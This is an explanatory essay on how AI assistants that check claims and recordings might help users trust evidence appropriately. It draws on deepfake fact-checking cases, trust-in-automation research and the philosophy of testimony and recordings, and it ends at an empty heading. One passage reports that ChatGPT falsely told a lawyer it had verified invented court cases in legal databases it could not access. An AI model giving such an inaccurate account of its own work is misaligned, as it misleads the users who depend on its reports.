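# Designing AI assistants that help users rebuild calibrated trust in evidence

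## Calibrated trust, credulity and blanket skepticism

People now ask AI assistants whether a claim is true or a recording is genuine, partly because of deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI to look or sound like authentic recordings. Some people believe deepfakes, while others learn that forgery is easy and start to doubt authentic recordings too. That doubt helps anyone caught on film who wants to dismiss the footage as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. An assistant that checks evidence is one kind of verifier, meaning a person or tool that tells users whether they can rely on a claim or recording. It has to help with both false belief and excessive doubt, and a remedy for one can easily make the other worse.

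In March 2026, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, users of the social network X got contradictory answers from its built-in assistant, Grok, about whether a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was real. Rumours that Netanyahu had died in an Iranian strike had circulated for about a week when he posted the video, which showed him meeting the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee. One user got the reply that the clip was satirical AI content with invented dialogue. Another got the reply that it was authentic, with supporting details such as natural gaits and consistent shadows. Huckabee then wrote that the meeting had taken place that day and that he had been there.

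Suppose a third user asks the same question, and the recording is authentic. The assistant may raise a false alarm, which means calling true or authentic material false or fake, and the user may believe it. Or the assistant may correctly say that the recording is authentic, and the user may ignore it, perhaps because they have seen Grok contradict itself or have decided that no video proves anything any more. The user ends up doubting an authentic recording in both cases, but should have relied on the assistant less in the first and more in the second.

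Something close to both failures had already happened with a video that Netanyahu posted two days earlier from a café near Jerusalem. Grok called that one a deepfake as well. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, describes how the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM sent the clip to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video. Three independent expert teams examined it and found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. By then, in Chowdhury's account, the internet had made up its mind. (That is a reading of posts on X. Nobody polled the viewers.)

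False alarms can also hurt people who never consulted the assistant. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that Grok misidentified an authentic 2025 photograph of a malnourished girl in Gaza as an old picture from Yemen, and that a French lawmaker who had shared it then faced public accusations of spreading disinformation. The opposite error, accepting a fake as real, produces credulity. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in June 2025 hundreds of users asked Grok about an AI-made video of a bombed airport, and Grok replied at least once that it "likely shows real damage".

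### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard vocabulary for these failures comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the agent delivers. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it, since someone may trust a tool but lack the time to use it, or distrust it but use it anyway because the alternative is too much work. Trustworthiness, in Lee and See's scheme, is the agent's actual capability.

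Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability, and it tends to produce overreliance, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours and ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, the result is distrust, which tends to produce underreliance, as in Lee and See's example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

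Two refinements of calibration, resolution and specificity, matter for assistants that check evidence. Resolution is how finely a user's trust varies with the assistant's capability. A user who gives every answer the same moderate trust has poor resolution, even if that level is right on average. Specificity is whether trust depends on the task and the moment. An assistant might be good at finding the first upload of a photograph and bad at judging from the pixels whether AI made it, and it might be worse at both in the first hour of a breaking story. A user with one overall opinion of the assistant will trust it too much for some tasks and too little for others.

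It would be a mistake to judge an assistant by how much its users trust it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers, chosen at random, were wrong, and participants could search the web freely. People who reported more trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out across all the questions.

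That cancellation is partly due to the study's design, because few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time. If it were right nine times in ten, high trust would probably help on average, but trusting users would still accept the one wrong answer. Trusting right answers more than wrong ones helps at any error rate, but the participants did this poorly. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer whether or not it was correct. Checking was mostly a matter of habit, with 82 people opening outside, non-AI websites for all six questions and 63 opening them for none.

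*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats appropriate reliance as two requirements: following good advice and not following bad advice. A study that reports only how often users agreed with an assistant measures neither. It also can't distinguish users who followed the advice from users who would have given the same answer alone, so some researchers record each user's answer before showing the advice and count how often users switch.

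### Measuring discernment and bias

Trust is an attitude toward a source, while credulity and blanket skepticism show up in how people treat individual claims and recordings. A credulous person accepts items that the available evidence does not support, and a blanket skeptic doubts true and false items alike, whatever the evidence for each. Psychologists use two measures from signal detection theory, a framework that began in the study of the senses, to separate a general leaning toward belief or doubt from an inability to tell true from false.

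Show someone a set of items, some true and some false, and ask which they accept. Let H be the share of the true items accepted and F the share of the false items accepted. Then:

- discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. The formulas are based on a model in which each item seems more or less plausible to the reader. True items seem more plausible on average, but the perceived plausibility of true items and of false items each follows a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The reader accepts any item whose plausibility is above some threshold. Discernment, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and when it is zero, the reader is guessing. Response bias, c, is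 the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks, and it is positive when the reader leans toward rejecting items and negative when the reader leans toward accepting them.

*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas, but conventions vary. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 256,337 true-or-false judgments, a positive bias means a tendency to answer "true". Psychologists also call F the false-alarm rate, which is confusing here because a verifier's false alarm is the opposite mistake.

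Suppose a platform shows its users a general warning that any video or report may be an AI fake. Acceptance of true items falls from 80% to 65%, and acceptance of false items from 40% to 25%. (The numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True items accepted (H) | 80% | 65% |
| False items accepted (F) | 40% | 25% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.09 | 1.06 |
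| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | +0.14 |
| Correct judgments per 100 items, 90 of them true | 78 | 66 |
| Correct judgments per 100 items, 10 of them true | 62 | 74 |

Before the warning, z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.09 and c is −0.29. Afterwards, z(H) is 0.39 and z(F) is −0.67, so d′ is 1.06 and c is 0.14. Discernment barely changes, but the threshold shifts from a leaning toward acceptance to a leaning toward rejection. Someone who measured only belief in the false items would see it fall by more than a third and conclude that the warning had worked.

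Whether a reader benefits from becoming more skeptical depends on the base rate, the share of true items among everything the reader meets. Suppose 90 of 100 items are true. If the reader used to accept 72 of the true items and 4 of the false ones, and now accepts 58.5 and 2.5, the reader has lost 13.5 true beliefs to avoid 1.5 false ones. This could still be worthwhile if a false belief did more than nine times as much damage as a missed true one, which is plausible for a phone call in a cloned voice asking for money but much less so for ordinary news.

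When most items are false, the result reverses. With 10 true items in 100, the same warning eliminates 1.5 true beliefs and prevents 13.5 false ones. At an even split, the gains and losses cancel, at 7.5 each. An experiment with equal numbers of true and false items can therefore make suspicion look harmless when it would do real damage in a mostly truthful news diet. The share of true items also complicates the design of an assistant. People presumably ask about items that already look doubtful, so the share may be low among their questions, and suspicion may serve them well there. It becomes a problem if they apply the same suspicion to everything else they read.

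An intervention that improved discernment might instead raise acceptance of true items from 80% to 90% and lower acceptance of false ones from 40% to 25%. That would raise d′ from 1.09 to 1.96 and leave c at about −0.30. In the mostly true set, the reader would gain 9 true beliefs and drop 1.5 false ones.

The acceptance of true items may deserve more attention than it gets. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news (a standardized difference of 1.12). They also underrated true news more than they overrated false news, though this lean toward skepticism was small (0.32). It was marked for headlines that went against a participant's political side, and there was no sign of it for congenial ones. A warning that makes such readers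 more suspicious of everything would add to the skepticism they already show toward true news. The items were news headlines, so the result may not carry over to a video with no source attached.

A suspicious temperament doesn't seem to protect people from false claims either. Puebla and colleagues asked 634 people, nearly all of them students at Chilean universities, to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true. They also measured "naïve skepticism", a habit of rejecting claims from science, government or the official press without weighing the evidence. People who scored high on it were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and accepted more of the false ones, though their overall tendency to accept or reject headlines was close to other people's. This is a correlation, and the questionnaire asks about distrust of particular institutions. The high scorers may therefore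 doubt official sources but believe unofficial ones, which isn't strictly blanket skepticism. Still, the result fits older findings that Lee and See review, in which people who were generally readier to trust others were no more gullible than the rest and, in one study, were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy.

### Four jobs for an assistant

An assistant can try to raise discernment in four ways, which the café video illustrates. The first is to give a verdict, in this case that the video was very likely authentic. The second is to show the evidence, which was plentiful here. In *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, Tuquero (2026) matched beams and shelves in the footage to an earlier video of the café, and the café had posted its own pictures of the visit.

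The assistant can explain its doubt. Some of the detection tools that the WITNESS experts used flagged odd pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts put down to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. Two Northwestern University researchers who analysed the videos for Tuquero got mixed results. A good explanation would include both findings and the reasons the conclusion stands. Finally, the assistant can coach the user to judge the next clip better without help, for instance by explaining how video compression smears small details.

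These jobs fail in different ways. A bare verdict gives the user almost no way to tell whether it is right. Evidence lets the user check, but checking takes time and effort. "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting," says Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026). Ibrahim and colleagues recommend statements of uncertainty and user education as remedies for overreliance, but an assistant that hedges on every answer only gives another general warning. Coaching can have the same problem. The viewers who examined the café video frame by frame were looking for the kind of visual glitch that people associate with deepfakes, and they found many.

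Different kinds of evidence bear on how well assistants do these jobs. Philosophical argument can show what would justify a user in believing an assistant, though not whether users reason that way. A controlled experiment can show that a particular design changes H, F or reliance for the people and items tested. A test of the model alone can show how often its verdicts are right and whether its stated confidence matches that accuracy. An audit of products already in use can show which errors the public is exposed to. For example, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Grok and a Gemini model had presented a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as a real photograph. A survey can show what people say they trust and how they say they check, though their behavior may differ.

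## When it is justified to believe what one is told, by a person or by an AI

Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or last night's football comes from other people. Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any statement offered as true that others may base a belief on. This includes a stranger's directions as well as a witness's evidence in court.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies a hearer in believing what a speaker says. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe the speaker without such reasons, unless there is a defeater (a reason that cancels a justification one would otherwise have). The two camps give different advice to someone who has just learned how easy it is to fake a voice or a document, and their advice leads to different designs for an assistant.

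### Reasons to believe the speaker

Hume argued in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, not because of any connection between reports and truth that they could know before experience. Their confidence should therefore match the strength of that record. A hundred cases for and fifty against support only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred for and one against support a fairly strong one. Hume also lists grounds for suspicion: the witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in the matter, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. Grok's two answers about the Netanyahu video contradicted each other, which gave anyone who saw both a similar reason to doubt a single source.

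The best argument for reductionism is that the alternative permits gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a random blogger. If hearers need no positive reasons, a reader is justified in believing whatever the blogger writes unless the reader knows of a reason to doubt it.

The main objection to reductionism, which C. A. J. Coady pressed in 1992, is that nobody has enough first-hand evidence to establish that people generally tell the truth. They would have to check people's reports against the facts, and most of that checking relies on further reports. Nobody has time to confirm history and biology personally either. If reductionism demands such first-hand evidence, hardly anyone is justified in believing anything they are told.

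A rule that ties belief to past experience will also lead careful people to reject some true reports of unfamiliar events, which are common in breaking news. Hume himself gives the example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost because he had never known anything like it. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", but the reports were true.

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, replies to Coady that the hearer only has to show that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement, not that testimony in general is reliable. To do so, the hearer may use everything they already know, including things they learned from others. A speaker is trustworthy about a statement if they are sincere and competent, where competent means that if they sincerely asserted it on that occasion, it would be true. A hearer can therefore believe someone who is notoriously muddled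 about what they ate for breakfast, but should hesitate to believe a normally reliable person who has an emotional stake in the matter.

To be justified in believing a speaker, a hearer has to monitor the speaker for signs of dishonesty or ignorance and react to them, but doesn't have to check everyone's background. This monitoring happens mostly without conscious effort. While monitoring, the hearer may assume by default that the speaker is sincere and knows everyday things, such as their own name. On subjects that people often get wrong, which surely include whether a video is a deepfake, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities.

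It is doubtful that monitoring works. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, cites a review by Bond and DePaulo of 384 research samples, in which people judging lies in real time scored within a few points of 50%, about the same as guessing. Herbert argues that monitoring is also unnecessary for reliability where most speakers are honest. Someone who believes everybody in an honest community will usually get the truth, just as someone who draws blindfolded from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones will usually get a red one.

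Suppose a listener who judges statements by how people speak accepts 64% of true statements and 50% of lies. (The split is invented, but on an even mix it gives 57% accuracy, the higher figure that Herbert mentions.) If 90 of 100 statements are true, someone who believes everything ends up with beliefs that are 90% true. The listener's beliefs are 92% true, but the listener also rejects 32 true statements. If only half the statements are true, the listener's judgment raises the share of true beliefs from 50% to 56%, which is still very poor. Watching how people speak therefore adds little in an honest environment and isn't enough to make beliefs reliable in a dishonest one. Comparing a claim with what one already knows might work much better, but Herbert concedes that these experiments hardly tested that.

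### A default right to believe

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. He called the second disposition the principle of credulity, and considered it a healthy instinct that experience of deceit gradually restrains. He argued by analogy with perception that people don't have to prove their eyes are reliable before believing what they see, and that whatever entitles them to start by trusting their eyes also entitles them to start by trusting each other.

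Tyler Burge gave the modern version in 1993. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept what someone presents as true if it is intelligible and there are no stronger reasons against it. Burge's reasoning is that intelligible content presented as true is a sign of a rational source, and rational sources tend to give the truth. As Herbert reads Burge, only reasons available to the hearer can remove this entitlement, and the hearer doesn't have to look for them.

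Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that the default entitlement to believe what one is told rests on the human ability to learn from others, which is reliable when it works normally in normal conditions. The hearer doesn't have to prove that conditions are normal. Burge later gave up the more ambitious claim that the justification for believing testimony can sometimes be independent of sense experience, but this entitlement doesn't depend on that claim.

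The objection is again gullibility. Fricker calls the default right to believe what one is told "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". In an example from Jennifer Lackey, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, aliens drop a notebook on the street. It seems to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to disbelieve it but no idea whether aliens tell the truth, and it seems irrational to believe it. Some non-reductionists reply that hearers must at least stay on the lookout for defeaters. Fricker thinks this concedes most of the position, because a duty to watch constantly for signs of untrustworthiness is hardly different from a duty to assess the speaker.

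Lackey's own view, dualism, combines the two. *Learning from Words*, Philosophy Now's review of Lackey's book of that name, explains that Lackey thinks both older camps are mistaken. In Lackey's view, a hearer's belief is justified only if the speaker's statement is reliable and the hearer has some positive reasons for accepting it. The finder of the alien notebook has no such reasons. In another of Lackey's cases, Max has known Ethel for ten years and has excellent grounds for trusting her, but Ethel is in a crisis that nobody knows about and her latest report is unreliable, so Max's belief in it is not justified.

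Dualism makes justification depend partly on the speaker's reliability, so the hearer's reasons can be fairly weak. This helps it account for children who believe what they are told and for people who follow a stranger's directions. But it also has the awkward implication that Max isn't justified, despite having done everything a careful listener could do. A dualist can reply that Max is blameless and that a blameless belief may still be badly founded, but this won't satisfy anyone who thinks justification should depend on what a person can tell from their own position.

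### Learning that forgeries are common

Suppose a man reads that fraudsters clone voices and then gets a message in his sister's voice saying she is in hospital. In Fricker's analysis, his belief rests on the premises that his sister said it and that she is trustworthy on the matter. A forgery would make the first premise false. His sister is no more likely to lie than she was yesterday, so doubting her character would not help. He needs a way to establish who is speaking, such as ringing her on her usual number.

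On Hume's view, someone who learns about voice cloning should lower their confidence in voice messages by as much as experience of such messages warrants, and a few notorious frauds don't show that many messages are fake. The news about voice cloning is itself testimony, so a reductionist needs reasons to believe it too. If the news persuaded them to reject all testimony, they would lose their grounds for worrying about cloned voices.

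On Burge's view, the mere possibility of forgery doesn't affect his entitlement to believe the message, since lies and mistakes were always possible. But the entitlement depends on normal conditions, so it matters if he learns that fakes are common among the messages people like him receive. Before he read the news, he would have been warranted in believing even a cloned message, because Burge allows for warranted false beliefs. Now he has a reason that may override the entitlement. Lackey's view has the stranger consequence that even if the message is true and really came from his reliable sister, the news may have weakened his reasons so much that he isn't justified in believing it. A phone call would restore the justification.

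Fricker offers the most useful rule for deciding when general facts count against a particular belief. If a significant percentage of things of some kind lack a property, one shouldn't infer that a particular one has it merely because it is of that kind. The word "merely" limits the rule to beliefs that have only this general support. If many urgent messages from unknown numbers are fake, a man shouldn't believe that one is from his sister merely because it is in her voice. But a message that comes from her own number and mentions what they talked about at lunch belongs to a much smaller class, in which fakes are probably far rarer.

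Fricker also distinguishes evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that only cancel the right to presume the speaker is trustworthy. News that forgeries are common usually just cancels that right, so it is a reason to check a message but doesn't show that the message is fake. Blanket skeptics confuse the two, and go from "I can't assume this is real" to "this is probably fake".

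That step would be correct if most such messages were fake. After a check confirms a message, the odds that it is genuine equal the odds beforehand, which depend on the share of fakes, multiplied by how many times more likely a genuine message is to be confirmed than a fake. Suppose a genuine message is 20 times more likely to be confirmed.

| Share of such messages that are fake | Chance this one is genuine, before checking | Chance after one confirmation |
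|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.95% |
| 20% | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% |

If one in five voice messages asking for money is fake, the recipient shouldn't send money based on the voice alone, but one good check is enough for most purposes. If nine in ten are fake, the recipient needs more than one check. Each check has to be independent of the forger, so a second message in the same voice would add almost no evidence.

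### When to stop questioning

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that the aim should be for people to place trust intelligently rather than to increase trust. Intelligent trust means trusting the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, which requires evidence that people can assess. This is close to what automation researchers mean by calibrated trust. It also seems to take a lot of work, and nobody can assess everything.

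C. Thi Nguyen describes one kind of trust as an unquestioning attitude, "a disposition against deliberating" (quoted in Magnus, 2025, *On trusting chatbots*). A climber who trusts a rope in this way stops wondering whether it will hold. The attitude doesn't depend on the rope having good intentions, so people can take it toward software as well. Because their attention is limited, people can hardly avoid trusting many things this way, but it leaves them badly exposed when one of those things fails.

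Magnus thinks people should not extend this attitude to chatbots and should believe their output only after reflection. That seems right for an assistant whose accuracy nobody knows. But a verifier saves its users little work if they have to deliberate about every answer. O'Neill's advice and Nguyen's description are compatible if people question and trust at different times. The climber inspects the rope before the climb, trusts it during the climb, and throws it away after a bad fall. Similarly, a user who has good evidence that an assistant is reliable at one task might stop questioning it on that task and keep questioning it on everything else.

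### Whether an assistant's output is testimony

Philosophers developed these accounts for human speakers, and it isn't obvious that they carry over. If trustworthiness requires sincerity, a speaker has to have beliefs that their words could match or misrepresent. Magnus argues that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense and so can be neither sincere nor knowledgeable. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, draw on an older argument by Bernard Williams. A person can assert something they don't believe without anything having gone wrong in them, but a machine whose output departs from its internal state has merely broken down. (Williams was writing in 1973. A language model that someone instructs to play a liar will produce falsehoods while working perfectly.)

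A different argument concerns responsibility. On what philosophers call the assurance view, someone who tells you that it is raining gives you a kind of guarantee, which is part of your reason to believe them. An article in The Conversation applies this view to ChatGPT. If a friend carelessly lets your tulips die, you may feel betrayed, but if an automatic sprinkler fails, you can only be disappointed. The article argues that ChatGPT is like the sprinkler because it can't take responsibility for what it tells people, so they shouldn't trust it, though they may sometimes be justified in relying on it.

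If an assistant doesn't testify, its output may be more like an instrument reading. Fricker describes a "barometer" approach to a group of creatures, in which an observer learns about the world from correlations between their sounds and the facts, without treating the sounds as speech. She doesn't count what the observer learns this way as knowledge from testimony. We trust a thermometer in the same way, without needing it to be sincere. But a thermometer measures one quantity with a known error. A chatbot's accuracy, as Magnus points out, varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the version of the software, so a single figure for its reliability isn't very useful.

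Magnus goes further, arguing that a chatbot has a model of discourse but not of the world, which would make it unfit to be an authority on anything. One example is a 2023 case in which two lawyers were fined for citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. Assistants that can search no longer have that limitation, but the arguments about belief and responsibility don't depend on it.

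In 2020, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller proposed the category of quasi-testimony for machine output that resembles testimony but lacks some of its essential features, such as a speaker whom others can blame or punish. Álvarez and Espinosa consider the term inadequate for generative AI. They think testimony is valuable because social norms govern it and people who lie risk their reputation, whereas an AI system only processes information. They accept that audiences may treat the output as testimony in practice.

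Quasi-testimony also has critics from the other side. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends AI testimony and argues that the category of quasi-testimony is unnecessary, while accepting that AI testimony needs its own norms. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, recommends leaving the concept of testimony unchanged and reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, as scientists reason with an analogy. Choosing which AI system to consult then resembles the familiar problem of choosing which expert to believe. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but not a credible ordinary testifier.

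This dispute matters little to a reductionist, because a track record can support belief in a person or a gauge. It matters far more to a non-reductionist who thinks we have a default right to believe what we are told because we can presume that intelligible statements have a rational source. If a chatbot isn't such a source, its users have no default right to believe it and need positive reasons.

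An assistant can avoid part of the problem by passing on someone else's words. If it says "the video is authentic", the user depends on the assistant for the whole claim. If it instead says "Ambassador Huckabee wrote that the meeting took place and that he was there", the user depends on Huckabee for the truth of the claim and on the assistant only to report his words accurately, which a link makes easy to check. Even someone who denies that machines testify can accept that Huckabee does, and that his testimony reaches the user through the assistant much as it might through a telephone. The user can also apply Hume's tests to Huckabee and notice that an ambassador may have an interest in the matter. But the assistant still chooses which sources to quote, and when it blends several of them into one confident sentence, that sentence is the assistant's own assertion.

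### What a designer would have to provide

A user who needs positive reasons to believe an assistant needs to know how often it has been right, and the case of the lawyer who asked ChatGPT to vouch for its own cases shows why someone else has to supply that record. The record should also cover each task separately. Fricker thinks that an explanation of why a speaker said something is a better guide than a tally of past successes. An assistant should likewise show what it based an answer on, so that the user can see whether "authentic" came from the café's own photographs or from the look of the shadows. The designer also has to replace the cues that people look for in each other, even though those cues are weak. Magnus notes that chatbots can write in the style of an expert whether or not the content is true, so the designer has to add signals of doubt deliberately and make sure they appear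 more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

If users may believe what they are told by default, the assistant's main duty is to show them reasons to doubt it. When an assistant finds contrary evidence and leaves it out, the user remains entitled to believe only because they don't know about that evidence. In the café video example, the assistant should therefore mention the odd pixels. It should also make clear whether a warning is evidence against this particular video or only a reminder that such videos are often fake. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes meets neither requirement, because it appears under correct and incorrect answers alike.

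On Lackey's view, an assistant needs both accurate verdicts and good explanations, and designers can't trade one for the other. Users have no reason to believe an accurate verdict if they can't see the grounds for it, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict gives them reasons to believe something false. Accuracy and explanation therefore need separate tests. On the assurance view, the company has to give the guarantee, since the model can't. The company could publish its corrections and notify everyone to whom the assistant gave a false verdict.

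## What a recording proves once it can be forged

When witnesses disagree about a public event, people look for a recording. It seems to settle the matter because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty the way testimony does. Deepfakes weaken that independence, and philosophers disagree about how much value recordings lose as evidence as a result.

### Recordings as a check on testimony

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings support ordinary trust in testimony by making it risky to say false things. A recording can also correct a false statement after someone has made it. Richard Nixon spent months in 1974 denying any part in the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denials to the public. After a long legal fight, he surrendered a June 1972 tape, made by his own secret recording system, on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's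 investigation. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks.

Recordings also discourage false testimony, which Rini considers the more important effect. Anyone who describes a public event knows that a phone or security camera may have captured it, so even a dishonest witness has a reason to stick to the facts. In 2017 Donald Trump hinted on Twitter that there might be tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. No tapes appeared. Many observers took this as support for Comey, who knew about Nixon's recorder and had good reason to expect another. Rini suspects that people misreport public events much less than before recording was widespread, but offers examples rather than measurements, so the size of the deterrent is unknown.

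Suppose a politician says something offensive on a live video call, and the staff claim that an actor did it with a real-time face swap. Experts argue for weeks over lip movements, and people end up believing the side they already supported. Rini calls this a backstop crisis. After a few of these crises, liars have less to fear from being recorded because they can always call any recording a deepfake, so testimony becomes less reliable along with recordings.

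Rini's argument depends on the difference between looking at a photograph, which is close to seeing the thing itself, and looking at a painting, which requires trusting the painter. Rini once saw a painting of a ruined temple in Sicily that looked wrong, and a photograph confirmed that the painter had used an impossible viewpoint. If people come to treat recordings like paintings, each recording becomes one more piece of testimony and can't serve as an independent check on other testimony.

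Photographs have been easy to alter for decades without any such collapse. Rini replies that people could always check a doubtful photograph against video, but they have nothing similar for checking video. Video is also more gripping than a still image, and machine learning lets forgers fake it in bulk and at short notice. Speed matters when somebody asks for a second recording. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm, and said that none of the more than 100 journalists present had caught it on camera. Reporters then found two videos of it from different angles. These were convincing partly because nobody could have faked a matching pair overnight, which is no longer a safe assumption.

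### How much footage tells a viewer

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, describes the loss in terms of information. A video carries information that an event happened if such a video is likelier to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. The amount of information depends on the ratio of the two probabilities:

- likelihood ratio = P(footage, if the event happened) ÷ P(footage, if it did not)

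To find the new odds that an alleged event happened, a viewer who sees convincing footage of it multiplies the earlier odds by a ratio. The ratio is how often such footage exists when the allegation is true, divided by how often it exists when the allegation is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that convincing footage exists for 50% of true allegations and, before deepfakes, existed for 0.1% of false ones. The ratio was then 50 ÷ 0.1, or 500. If forgery raises the 0.1% to 5%, the ratio falls to 10.

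| Chance the event happened, before seeing footage | After footage with a ratio of 500 | After footage with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 9% |
| 10% | 98% | 53% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 91% |

The possibility of forgery matters most for surprising claims. Footage used to be enough to make a one-in-a-hundred allegation probable, but now the allegation remains improbable even with footage. Footage is still good evidence for a claim that was already as likely as not. People who say that video "proves nothing any more" are treating footage as equally likely whether the claim is true or false, when it is ten times as likely if the claim is true.

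The ratio also varies with the subject. Forgers make what somebody wants to see, so a tape of a candidate taking a bribe deserves more suspicion than one of a council discussing drainage. If two recordings each have a ratio of 10 and are independent, their combined ratio is 100, but the second adds very little if the same forger could easily have made both.

Forgery hardly changes how strongly *missing* footage counts against a claim. In the example, footage is absent in 50% of cases where the claim is true and 99.9% of cases where it is false, so its absence halves the odds that the claim is true. Once deepfakes are available, footage is absent in 95% of false cases, and its absence still lowers the odds by almost half.

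Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but doubt that the loss is serious. They compare photographs with animal signals. Harmless milk snakes copy the stripes of venomous coral snakes, but predators still avoid stripes because several pressures keep the copies from becoming too common. Similar pressures help keep photographs informative. Senders and receivers often both want accurate pictures, cameras work largely automatically, and communities punish people they catch cheating. A fake also takes more effort than an honest picture. Even if fakes outnumbered honest images, trusting images might still be worthwhile when a mistaken belief does little harm, as with fake cat videos.

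The point about effort is weaker now. In 2022 a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing skills and a lot of footage of the target, whereas now a written prompt is often enough. Atencia-Linares and Artiga conceded that photographs could stop working as signals if honest and fake ones became equally easy to make. They also argue that forgery limits itself, since a fake deceives people only while they trust recordings. That limit applies to forgers who want to be believed, but not to those who flood the public with contradictory videos so that people stop trusting any of them, a tactic that Rini expects authoritarian governments to use.

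### What norms and institutions contribute

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that viewers have always depended on other people to learn from recordings, rather than simply seeing the truth in them. Just as someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed and maintained it, someone who watches news footage relies on people who film, edit and publish under rules against faking. Deceptive deepfakes break those rules, and so make a practice that was never perfect somewhat less reliable. Habgood-Coote rejects Rini's view that they turn one kind of knowledge into another.

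A good deal of history supports this reply. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later Eugène Appert sold montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune that put the heads of real Communards on actors' bodies. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes," and some footage of that year's naval battles between Spain and the United States showed toy boats.

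Newspapers dealt with faked photographs through changing norms rather than better cameras. Journalists, and later press photographers, built a professional identity around reporting facts, and turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. Some papers still printed faked pictures in the 1920s and 1930s, but manipulation became less common after that.

Nixon's tape fits this account fairly well. It was convincing less because it sounded like him than because it came from his own recorder and he had handed it over. If a president today claimed that such a tape was a voice clone, he would have to explain why he had handed over a forgery.

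Part of Habgood-Coote's case is out of date, though. The article calls most deepfakes "superbly janky" and stresses how much skill a good one takes, which was fair in early 2023 but isn't now. Norms also mainly restrain people with something to lose, so they restrain a press photographer, who could lose a career over a faked picture, more than an anonymous uploader, who could lose only an account.

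Rini's argument therefore holds best for footage from unknown sources. A stranger's phone video used to be a serious threat to a liar and is now a weaker one. People whom others tend to disbelieve may lose the most. As Rini notes, smartphone videos of police brutality let Black Americans confront a public that had doubted them. Fallis's ratio still applies too, but social norms help explain why it differs so much between sources. A clip that a named news agency filmed and published may still have a ratio in the hundreds, while the same clip from a new account has a ratio of 10 or less.

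### Detectors, watermarks and provenance records

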